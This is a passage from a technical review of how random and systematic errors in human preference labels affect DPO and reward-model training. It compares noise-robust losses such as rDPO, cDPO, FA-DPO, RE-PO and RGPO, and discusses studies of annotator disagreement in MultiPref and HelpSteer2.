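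The proof covers only the first part of training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. The first update follows the difference between the average representations of the two labelled groups. Label flips multiply this difference by 1 − 2ε but leave its direction unchanged, apart from a sampling error of order √(log N / N). If training stops early, the boundary between the classes has hardly moved from the orientation set by the first update. Memorisation happens later, and the theorem does not cover it. The three losses behave alike because their gradients point in the same direction at a margin of zero.

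The theorem is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to actual numbers. It requires cos φ to be below 1/5, so the two centres must lie at least 157 degrees apart. It also requires tan²φ to be no larger than log N. These conditions can be met together only with datasets of more than 26 billion labels.

Im and Li fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary amounts of data, using sets of statements that Anthropic had built to test models for particular traits. The traits were a "desire to remove safety precautions" and a "willingness to make acausal trades", meaning deals with agents one cannot communicate with. The distance between the average representations of the two classes was 5.1 for the first trait and 18.3 for the second. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of five percentage points and averaged ten runs at each step.

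With all three losses, accuracy on held-out pairs was more robust to label noise for the well-separated trait. For the other trait, it began to fall linearly at a lower noise level. Separation also depended on the model. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separated the classes best and was the most robust, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated them worst and was the least robust. Im and Li suggest that developers measure separation before training and choose a noise-aware loss if it is low. However, the responses in their experiments were at most six tokens long, and the model only had to rank two given answers, so the results do not show how flipped labels affect the text that a model writes.

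### A third of 300,000 labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested a similar level of noise on more data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true scores for 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. In the noisy version, they drew each label from the Bradley–Terry probability implied by those scores, and 33.6% of the labels contradicted the true ranking. Most of the errors fell on pairs with similar scores rather than being spread evenly across all pairs.

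Reward models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were trained on growing shares of the noisy data, and each was then used to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to a new prompt. The highest true score reached this way rose roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons, both with and without noise. For the smaller model, this curve explained 99% of the variation without noise and 95% with it.

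The curve therefore kept its shape under noise, but it could still be lower throughout, and Aouad and colleagues don't report how much reward was lost. The slow growth suggests why large datasets can tolerate noise. On such a curve, discarding five of every six comparisons from the full dataset would lose only about a quarter of the improvement made since M = 600. Training also made only one pass over the data, so the model had little opportunity to memorise wrong labels.

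### Why some tests show tolerance and others steep loss

Three studies from 2026 tested plain DPO on randomly flipped preference labels, and their results look quite different. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and measured how it ranked held-out pairs. Zhu and colleagues used the harmlessness dialogues and had a GPT model judge the generated answers. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared their model's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels, so a 50% win rate would mean the flips did no harm.

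| Study | Measure | With fewer flips | With more flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 63.3% (none added) | 57.0% (40% flipped) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Win rate of generated answers | 59.3% (20% flipped) | 53.4% (40% flipped) |
| Luo and colleagues | Win rate against clean-label DPO | 45.9% (10% flipped) | 34.5% (30% flipped) |

Label noise affects the ranking test least. With 40% of the labels flipped, which removes 80% of the average signal, the model kept about half of its accuracy advantage over random guessing. Ranking depends only on the sign of the margin, which random flips preserve on average, but generated text also depends on the margin's size. A model trained on noisy labels can therefore rank most pairs correctly while its generated text improves less than it would have with clean labels.

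The measured harm also depends on the test. A model weakened by label errors can still win most comparisons against the untrained model, which was the baseline in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Small losses of quality show up more readily in comparisons with an otherwise identical model trained on clean labels, because it is a stronger opponent. Errors in the test labels can also hide damage. If a quarter of them are wrong at random, a perfect model scores 75% and any real loss of accuracy looks half as large.

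Separation varies even within one dataset. Zhu and colleagues split 128 of the Anthropic dialogue pairs by how clearly an untrained model distinguished the two responses. A reward model agreed with the labels on 83% of the clearer half but only 59% of the less clear half. Im and Li's results suggest that flipped labels do the most damage in the less clear half. No experiment has varied task, metric and separation one at a time, so it is uncertain how much each contributes.

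This tolerance depends on the errors being random. Cho and colleagues also flipped labels by response length, so that shorter responses tended to win. When 10% of labels were flipped this way, ranking accuracy fell to 51.7%, well below the result with 40% flipped at random. Random errors cancel out across similar pairs, but systematic errors add up, and the model learns them.

### Are 20% to 40% of labels wrong?

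Gao and colleagues write that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy. They base this on a table of ten estimates from other papers. Only one of these estimates, 19% to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench (a set of test questions for chatbots), concerns human annotators. The other nine are estimates of how often labels from language models and reward models differ from a reference, usually a human choice, so they are weak evidence of how often people choose wrongly.

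The human figure appears to be 100% minus the rate at which judges agreed, which would count all disagreement as error. Even if every disagreement came from a mistake, this would overstate the error rate, because two annotators who share a true preference and err independently at rate ε disagree 2ε(1 − ε) of the time. Under those assumptions, disagreement of 19% to 37% implies an error rate of about 11% to 25%. Disagreement in that range could also occur without any errors. If people split 80 to 20 on every pair as a matter of taste, two of them will disagree 32% of the time.

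Other estimates have the same weakness. Im and Li cite a noise rate of 25% to 30% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independent reward model agreed with 75% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset scored by GPT-4, and that human agreement with the dataset was 59% to 68%. It also reports that GPT-4 often gave the chosen and rejected responses the same score, which makes the label arbitrary rather than wrong. Agreement rates don't measure label error. To estimate that, researchers would have to ask annotators to carefully reconsider their own choices.

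### A bug in UltraFeedback

Some labels are wrong under any interpretation. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses and GPT-4's scores and written critiques of them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a widely used version that labels the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. A response that wrongly receives the top score therefore always becomes the chosen one. Developers used this version to train the chatbot Zephyr-7B-β.

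In late 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the chosen responses by score and found some near the top with highly negative critiques. Most of these had the maximum score of 10. Argilla first identified hundreds of such errors and later about 2,000, or roughly 3% of the dataset if each belongs to a different prompt. Unlike random flips, these errors affected only bad responses and always raised their scores.

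It is unclear how much these errors harmed training. Argilla trained its own model, Notus 7B, with Zephyr's method but replaced the overall score with the average of GPT-4's ratings on separate criteria. Argilla reports that Notus beat Zephyr on two benchmarks and matched it on a third. But the new scores changed the chosen response in about half of the pairs, far more than the bug had affected, so the comparison cannot isolate the bug's effect.

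That half doesn't measure the error rate either, because the two kinds of score can rank sound answers differently. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness and safety conflict, a single label has to favour one of them. Argilla left open which kind of score would train the better model once the faulty scores were corrected.

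## Training losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can keep the data and change the loss. The simplest assumption is that every label flips with the same probability ε. Two well-known losses make this assumption, but they move the fitted preference in opposite directions.

Let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the standard loss for a label with margin m. Had the annotator chosen the other response, the loss would be ℓ(−m). Label smoothing mixes the two:

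smoothed loss = (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m)

In DPO this goes by the name of conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that the smoothed loss differs from the clean DPO loss even on average. They look for a loss L that matches it once the flips average out. A true label with margin m enters the data unchanged with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, so L has to satisfy

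(1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m) = ℓ(m)

and the same equation with m and −m exchanged. The solution is

L(m) = [ (1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

This is robust DPO (rDPO). Smoothing adds a little of the opposite label's loss, while rDPO subtracts it.

Suppose 70% of the labels on many similar pairs favour A, and ε is 0.1. Under smoothing, the loss for "A wins" has a weight of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and the loss for "B wins" has a weight of 0.34, so the best-fitting probability that A wins is 66%. Under rDPO, the first weight is (0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75, so the best-fitting probability is 75%. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimal policy favours A by odds of about 760 to 1 with the smoothed margin, 4,800 to 1 with the uncorrected margin and 59,000 to 1 with the rDPO margin.

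Label smoothing trains on targets of 0.9 and 0.1, whereas rDPO in effect trains on 1.125 and −0.125. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) proves more generally that, for classifiers, correcting the loss for errors that are equally likely in both directions amounts to label smoothing with a negative rate.

Random flips pull the observed preferences towards an even split, and rDPO corrects for this. Smoothing pulls them further in the same direction, so if flips have reduced a clean preference of 75% to 70%, smoothing reduces it again. But smoothing also limits how far any one label can move the margin, which helps against memorised labels.

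### What an unbiased loss costs

The gradients show the difference for a single label. Each training step raises a label's margin in proportion to an update weight, the negative slope of the loss:

- DPO: σ(−m)
- cDPO: σ(−m) − ε
- rDPO: σ(−m) + ε / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.1, the cDPO weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.2, where the predicted preference is 90%, and larger margins are pulled back. In general, smoothing stops the predicted preference for a pair with a single label at 1 − ε. With the same ε, the rDPO weight never drops below 0.125. Plain DPO's updates shrink as the margin grows, but under rDPO each further unit of margin takes about the same number of steps, and the loss falls towards minus infinity.

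This happens whenever the observed preference exceeds 1 − ε, because no clean preference could produce that in the long run. In a small sample, chance can push the observed preference that high. If the clean preference is 80% and ε = 0.1, we expect 74% of labels to favour A, but in a sample of ten, at least nine will favour A about 22% of the time, which makes the best rDPO margin infinite.

Making the loss unbiased also makes it noisier. Since ℓ(m) − ℓ(−m) = −m, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' variance formula gives the rDPO loss a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)) · |m| / (1 − 2ε) around its clean value. This standard deviation is 0.375 times the size of the margin at ε = 0.1 and 2.45 times at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.4, every label also has an update weight of at least 2, twice the maximum in DPO, and the updates from flipped labels are just as large but in the wrong direction. The excess cancels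 only if the network averages over many similar pairs.

Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, proves a related result for classifiers that memorise their training labels. Correcting the loss very probably beats memorising the noisy labels for examples that appear often, but has a substantial chance of making predictions worse for rare ones. Pairs in a preference dataset with one label per pair count as rare unless they closely resemble one another.

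Another loss has the same target as rDPO without the runaway. It is the negative log-probability of the recorded label, flips included:

loss = −log[ (1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m) ]

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first consider this flip likelihood but reject it because it is a biased estimate of the clean loss. Its minimum is still at the clean preference rate. If 70% of the observed labels favour one response, the minimum is where 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.7, so p = 0.75. The loss cannot fall below −log 0.9, and the update weight shrinks when the policy firmly agrees or firmly disagrees with a label. The table compares the four losses at ε = 0.1. A negative margin means that the policy favours the rejected response.

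| Loss | Best fit to an observed 70% | Weight at margin −3 | Weight at margin 0 | Weight at margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 66% | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| rDPO | 75% | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Flip likelihood | 75% | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The first three losses make their largest updates on labels that contradict a confident policy. The flip likelihood treats such labels as probable errors, which protects a policy that is mostly right but slows the correction of one that is confidently wrong.

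### The rDPO guarantee and its tests

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with n labels, the average reward of the rDPO policy falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant times

√κ / ( γβ(1 − 2ε) ) · √(d / n)

Here d is the number of policy parameters, κ is small when the reference policy's responses cover the relevant features well, and γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest margin the policy can produce. The same guarantee under noise therefore requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, the same factor as for a simple average of flipped labels.

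The proof assumes that true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that labels flip independently at a known rate below one half. The policy's log-probabilities must be linear in d fixed features, apart from normalisation, and the parameters, features and rewards must be bounded. The pairs must come from the reference policy and vary in every direction of the feature space.

Limits on the parameters also cap the margins, so the theorem's assumptions rule out the unlimited margin growth that single labels can cause. A looser cap raises the number of labels required. γ is 0.25 when margins stay near zero but 0.018 when they can reach 4, which increases that number about 200-fold. For neural networks, the error bound includes a term that more data does not remove. The theorem also does not establish how much worse plain DPO would do on the same flipped labels.

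The clearest experimental success came with artificial noise. GPT-2 Large, a small, older language model, completed film reviews from their first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier provided the true score, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Ray Chowdhury and colleagues took 10,000 pairs with clearly different scores, flipped 40% of the labels and trained the model on them. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.99 with rDPO, the same as with DPO on clean labels. It was 0.88 with DPO on the flipped labels, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.82 with IPO, the squared loss that limits how far one label can move the margin.

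They also trained reward models on the flipped labels and then ran reinforcement learning. The average score was 0.78 with the standard loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction. Smoothing raised the score under RLHF but lowered it under DPO, which is a reason not to generalise from either result.

For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, whose label error rate is unknown, the researchers tried four values of ε and chose 0.1 because it gave the most accurate ranking of held-out pairs. They trained Llama 2 7B and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with the dataset's chosen responses. Relative to the model before preference training, the win rate improved by 51% with rDPO, 46% with DPO and 39% with cDPO. The comparison somewhat favours rDPO, because cDPO used the value of ε that suited rDPO. Later tests on data without added noise were less favourable to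 rDPO.

### Error rates that depend on the pair

Annotators are more likely to mislabel a pair of long, similar answers than a pair in which one answer is plainly wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) therefore replaces the single ε in the flip likelihood with a separate estimate for each pair. Its method, FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), computes the estimate with a logistic regression on six features: the average of, and the difference between, the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and scores under the policy.

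Training starts with a warm-up phase that fits the flip model using what the policy has learned before memorising many wrong labels. The algorithm then alternates between updating the flip model and updating the policy. A pair with an estimated flip probability of 0.5 has no effect on the policy. Above 0.5, the update favours the response that the annotator rejected.

Two theorems support the method, but each assumes that part of the problem is already solved. If the flip probabilities are correct, the loss has the same minimum as DPO on clean labels. If the policy already predicts the clean preferences correctly, gradient descent quickly finds the right flip model. Neither theorem guarantees that training will correct both the policy and the flip model when both start out wrong.

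The main experiments used artificially flipped labels. Xu and colleagues removed UltraFeedback pairs with close scores and used a randomly initialised logistic model to choose which of the remaining labels to flip. The model flipped a label when its estimated flip probability exceeded 0.8, and they adjusted the model to reach the desired share of flips. To make the task harder, they gave FA-DPO only the length features. The table shows results with 40% of the labels flipped. Win rates are against the model before preference training, as judged by GPT-4o.

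| Model and measure | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, held-out pairs ranked correctly | 65.0% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | 56.1% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, held-out pairs ranked correctly | 62.1% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 78.5% |
| Mistral 7B, win rate | 35.4% | 34.6% | 36.7% | 59.0% |

Neither uniform correction helped much, as one would expect when the errors follow a pattern. FA-DPO's advantage is large, but the simulator and the method both used a logistic function with overlapping features, and real mistakes may not take that form.

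Training Pythia 1B, a small model, with FA-DPO on the full UltraFeedback training set raised its ranking accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%. This run used all six features and no added flips. The win rate of the model's answers was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO. The method may have found real errors in the labels, but correcting them did not improve the answers in this test.

### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

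Labelling errors may depend more on the annotator than on the pair. *RE-PO*, by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), gives each annotator a reliability η, the probability that one of their labels matches an assumed error-free preference. It estimates reliability and trains the policy together by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model to those estimates.

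In the first step, RE-PO calculates the probability w that a label is correct. If the policy gives the recorded choice a preference probability of p, Bayes' rule yields

w = pη / ( pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) )

Suppose η is 0.9. If the policy gives the recorded choice a 50% chance (p = 0.5), w is 0.9. If that chance is only 5%, w falls to 0.32.

In the second step, the policy trains on the smoothed loss w ℓ(m) + (1 − w) ℓ(−m), and each annotator's estimated reliability is set to the average w of their labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues start every estimate at 0.9 and move it a tenth of the way towards the new average after each batch.

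With DPO as the base loss, the update weight is w − p. Substituting the formula for w gives exactly the weight of the flip likelihood with ε = 1 − η. RE-PO and FA-DPO therefore make the same update for the same error rate, but that rate depends on the annotator in RE-PO and on the pair in FA-DPO. By this formula, w is larger than p for any reliability above one half, so a suspect label loses most of its influence but still pushes slightly in the recorded direction. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' claim that a w near zero reverses the update towards the true preference.

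Their theorem states that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the policy already predicts the error-free preferences perfectly. They tested this with Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small model, by treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth and adding random errors to them. The estimates closely tracked the true reliability with one simulated annotator and with two.

The main benchmark tests added no artificial errors to the labels. The UltraFeedback-based training data did not identify annotators, so RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from one annotator and learned a single reliability value. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate of Mistral 7B was 35.5% with RE-PO, 29.7% with smoothing, 28.5% with DPO and 28.1% with rDPO. For Llama 3 8B, it was 44.1% with RE-PO, 41.3% with smoothing, 40.8% with DPO and 37.3% with rDPO.

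Much of the Mistral gain depended on the starting value for reliability. Starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9 lowered the result to about 31%, only two or three points above DPO. Cao and colleagues report these trials on the same benchmark, so 0.9 may have done best partly by luck.

Training with RE-PO on MultiPref, a dataset with the choices of 227 identified people, raised Llama 3 8B from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral 7B from 28.8% to 31.8%. This is better evidence on human feedback, but the comparison is only with plain DPO, so it does not show whether using a separate reliability for each person worked better than one shared value would have.

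*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability from the labels alone, before the policy starts training. Its method, reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO), needs several labels per pair. For each annotator, it fits a three-by-three table of the probability of each answer (A, B or tie) given each possible true answer. An annotator who avoids commitment, for instance, has a high probability of answering "tie" whatever the true answer is. Expectation-maximisation alternates between inferring the true answers and refitting these tables.

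RGPO then trains on the most probable answer for each pair, drops pairs where that answer is a tie, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The weights have a limited effect. With the scaling function that Huang and colleagues show, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a 3 to 2 vote among equally reliable annotators has 0.51, and an even split has 0.5. The weight slows the growth of confidence on a disputed pair, but it multiplies the whole loss without changing its target, so the best margin for a pair with its own parameters is still infinite.

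On MultiPref, Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 35.6% with DPO and 38.3% with RGPO. Without the agreement weights, RGPO reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from the inferred answers. One difference between these and an ordinary vote is that they removed more pairs, because the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%. Huang and colleagues also tried removing the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about, which gave 36.1%. This suggests that RGPO does more than discard doubtful pairs, but the two methods did not remove the same pairs, and Huang and colleagues did not check whether they removed the same number.

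On HelpSteer2, a second human dataset, RGPO again did better than DPO, scoring 31.8% against 28.8%. The model had scored 30.3% before any preference training, so on this measure much of RGPO's advantage came from avoiding the drop seen with DPO. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used the position of each annotation in the record instead, which may combine different people under one number. Even real identities are of limited use when people have labelled only a few pairs. Most MultiPref annotators with very low estimated reliability had supplied too little data for a stable estimate.

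### Discounting or reversing suspect labels

When annotator identities are unavailable, the policy's own margins can help identify wrong labels. ROPO (robust preference optimisation), which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines a noise-tolerant loss with repeated filtering of highly uncertain pairs. In Xu and colleagues' Llama test with 40% patterned flips, ROPO ranked 66.6% of held-out pairs correctly. This was slightly better than DPO's 65.0% but far behind FA-DPO.

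Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, go further and reverse suspect labels. Their method, posterior label correction, divides each pair among three possibilities: the label is right, it is flipped, or the pair is a tie. Let z be the pair's margin after subtracting the running average margin and dividing by the running standard deviation. The three possibilities have the scores

right: log π_right + z / τ₁
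flipped: log π_flipped − z / τ₁
tie: log π_tie − |z| / τ₂

The constants π set the starting balance, and the constants τ control how strongly the margin counts. The algorithm turns the scores into three weights that add up to one. The first applies to the DPO loss for the recorded label, the second to the DPO loss for the reversed label, and the third to a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. Training begins with plain DPO and gradually adds the corrections, which have a greater effect on pairs where one weight is clearly larger than the others.

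Because z measures distance from the average, it can be negative even when the policy agrees with the annotator. If the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has z = −1, which counts as evidence that its label was flipped. More seriously, a policy with a mistaken preference may reverse correct labels and then train on the reversed labels. Cho, Ahn and Yun acknowledge this risk of self-confirmation and offer no theoretical guarantee against it. In their tests with Qwen2.5 1.5B, removing the warm-up and the confidence rule lowered the average win rate from 59% to 49%, slightly worse than plain DPO.

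The complete PLC-DPO method averaged a 60.5% win rate against DPO trained on the same data, across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, with a reward model as the main judge. RE-PO averaged 49.2%, showing none of the improvement its developers had reported. ROPO nearly matched PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback, at 59.6% against 60.7%, but averaged only 46.7% overall and fell to 12.7% in its worst case. rDPO came second overall, at 55.5%. The experimental section cites Park and colleagues for rDPO rather than Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, so this score may not be for the latter's unbiased correction.

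When 5% to 30% of its training labels were artificially flipped, PLC-DPO still beat a DPO model trained on the original labels, winning 62% to 71% of comparisons. These figures come from the Vicuna test set, which has only 80 prompts, so they are uncertain by about 11 points either way. In a separate check of models trained on unaltered data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged answers to 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts. PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO was 56.8%, and ROPO's was 56.5%.

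The shares are a poor measure of how many labels are wrong. When Cho, Ahn and Yun flipped 5% of the labels, the average share for "flipped" was 26.5%, and when they flipped 30%, it was 47%. The average did rise as more labels were flipped, and with 20% flipped, a flipped label had a larger share than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. Errors already in the original data would account for some of the excess, but nobody knows how many there are. Cho, Ahn and Yun say that the shares guide training but don't establish which labels are wrong.

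### What the labels cannot reveal

Every method in this section needs to separate errors from real differences of opinion. Random flips with probability ε turn a clean preference p into an observed preference q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, so knowing q isn't enough to determine both p and ε. An observed preference of 70% is consistent with a clean preference of 70% with no errors, 75% with 10% errors, 83% with 20%, or 100% with 30%. If each pair has only one label, the data can be used to estimate at most q for a group of similar pairs, so collecting more of these labels cannot distinguish between combinations of p and ε that give the same q.

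Tuning ε on held-out labels does not solve this, since those labels contain the same mixture. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 because it gave the best ranking accuracy. That accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so the chosen value is not an estimate of how often annotators erred. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, an influential 2016 paper on loss correction, estimates the error rates first and then corrects the loss, but the first estimate still requires some basis.

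A structural assumption can provide that basis. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, 70% of labels favour A over B, and 70% favour B over C. If no labels are wrong, about 84% should favour A over C. If 10% are wrong, the true preference rates are 75% for each of the first two pairs and 90% for A over C, so 82% of the observed labels should favour A over C. Telling 84% from 82% reliably takes roughly 2,000 labels on each of the three pairs, and a small departure from the Bradley–Terry model could produce the same gap. FA-DPO instead assumes that the probability of an error is a logistic function of length and a few other features.

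Labels from several people on the same pair give a more precise estimate of q, but they do not separate p from ε, because each new label is another draw with the same probability q. However, if ε is the same everywhere and 95% of a large group agree on even one pair, ε cannot exceed 5%. Developers can also train on the vote shares directly.

Asking the same person twice is more informative. If 70% of people firmly prefer A, the rest firmly prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake, everyone repeats their first answer. If they each make a mistake 10% of the time, 18% of them change their answer, whatever the true split. This works only if the mistakes are independent and preferences are firm. Someone who misread the instructions may repeat the mistake, someone who remembers the first answer may copy it, and someone with no settled preference may change their answer without having made a mistake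 either time.

Annotator identities help in a different way, by linking the labels that one person gave to different pairs. On their own, they show only how reliable annotators are relative to each other. Suppose two annotators with the same underlying preferences label similar pairs, and the first favours the better-liked response in 70% of labels and the second in 66%. Their error rates could be 0% and 10%, or 10% and 18%.

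If several annotators judge the same pairs, and every pair has one true answer, the absolute rates follow as well. Let annotators 1, 2 and 3 have reliabilities η₁, η₂ and η₃, and let c₁₂ be twice the rate at which annotators 1 and 2 agree, minus 1. If their errors are independent, then c₁₂ = (2η₁ − 1)(2η₂ − 1), and likewise for the other two pairings, so

(2η₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃

Agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% give c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24, which imply reliabilities of 90%, 80% and 70% if the annotators do better than chance. RGPO uses the same principle with more annotators and three possible answers.

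That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each pair has one true answer. If 70% of annotators side with the majority on each pair only because of taste, and their tastes vary independently from pair to pair, the same formula gives each annotator a reliability of 70%. It then treats the majority choice as correct for everyone, so that any minority choice counts as a mistake. Finding out whether those minority choices were errors requires outside evidence, which could come from asking annotators to reconsider a random sample of their choices with more time and an explanation of the instructions.

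## When annotators disagree for good reasons

How much confidence a split vote justifies depends on why the annotators disagree. Suppose ten annotators vote 7 to 3 for response A. If the pair has one right answer, and each annotator independently finds it 70% of the time, A has about a 97% chance of being right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) looked at 39 datasets labelled by people and found that majority vote is underconfident as an estimate of the true label. If the vote instead reflects taste, the chance that the next person picks A is about 70%.

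Majority voting records "A" in both cases, just as it would after a 10–0 vote, so the final labels don't show which pairs annotators disagreed on.

### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the individual votes behind two datasets previously released only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs, chose one or declared a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators per pair scored each response separately from 1 to 5. The paper counts a one-point difference in scores as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

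A pair counts as contested if annotators chose opposite responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, so a developer who downloaded it would have seen less conflict than there was among the annotators.

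To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
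| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and sensible people could disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve things like length, complexity or an unclear request, and that most reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error.

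The evidence for the last part is weaker than for the first. "Errors" in the table are mistakes in the responses, which some annotators missed or minded less than others did. None of the ten causes covers careless annotation. The researchers also inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, so a careless click on the necklace pair would count as a disagreement about length. The study shows that most contested pairs have a plausible reason for disagreement, but not that each dissenter would stand by their choice.

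### How decisively reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues next asked whether reward models pick up these divisions. They trained models from Llama 3 8B on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's label as a separate example, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They measured decisiveness as the probability a model gives to the response it scores higher, which is never below 0.5.

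A good reward model would give two responses closer scores when annotators disagree about which is better than when they agree. The researchers found that contested pairs got score differences much like those of agreed pairs, even when the model had trained on all annotations. For example, a regression model trained on majority labels to predict HelpSteer2 scores directly had an average score difference of 1.57 on agreed pairs, 1.22 on contested ones and 1.34 on those with significant preferences on both sides. Where most annotators had declared a tie, the average was 0.86. The model therefore scored pairs that sharply divided annotators more like pairs they agreed on than like ties.

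A second measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), tests whether small margins identify the contested pairs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sharply contested pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen uncontested pair. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Bradley–Terry model trained on | Decisiveness, agreed pairs | Decisiveness, agreed ties | AUROC |
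|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.458 |
| MultiPref, all annotations | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.438 |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.482 |
| HelpSteer2, all annotations | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.489 |

Training on all annotations made the models less decisive on contested and uncontested pairs alike, so it did not help them tell the two apart. Large public reward models did no better on MultiPref. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.494, and Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron had 0.400, which means Nemotron tended to give contested pairs the larger margins. This may be because people disagree about responses that differ visibly, for instance in length, and the same difference drives the scores apart.

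This is the most direct evidence that reward models are overconfident about contested preferences, but four votes only roughly measure how contested a pair is. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response in every pair of a dataset. Four annotators would still disagree on 59% of the pairs, and no model could tell those from the other 41%, because the two groups differ only by chance. Chance must therefore explain some of the failure to detect contested pairs, but not all of it, since models that Zhang and colleagues built to represent disagreement did better on the same pairs.

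### Keeping the vote share

The simplest remedy is to record each response's share of the votes as a soft label and weight the two sides of the loss by those shares, as in the earlier example of ten annotators who split 7 to 3. This requires several votes per pair, and the dataset's publisher has to release them. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts keep disagreeing, the concept itself is often ambiguous, and the distribution of votes is then a far better estimate than any single vote.

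Training on soft labels is the same as training on every annotation separately, except for the weight given to pairs with different numbers of votes. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore apply to soft labels too. The hard part is learning to predict from the text alone which new pairs will divide people. When a pair has only a few annotators and they all happen to agree, its soft label is as extreme as a hard one.

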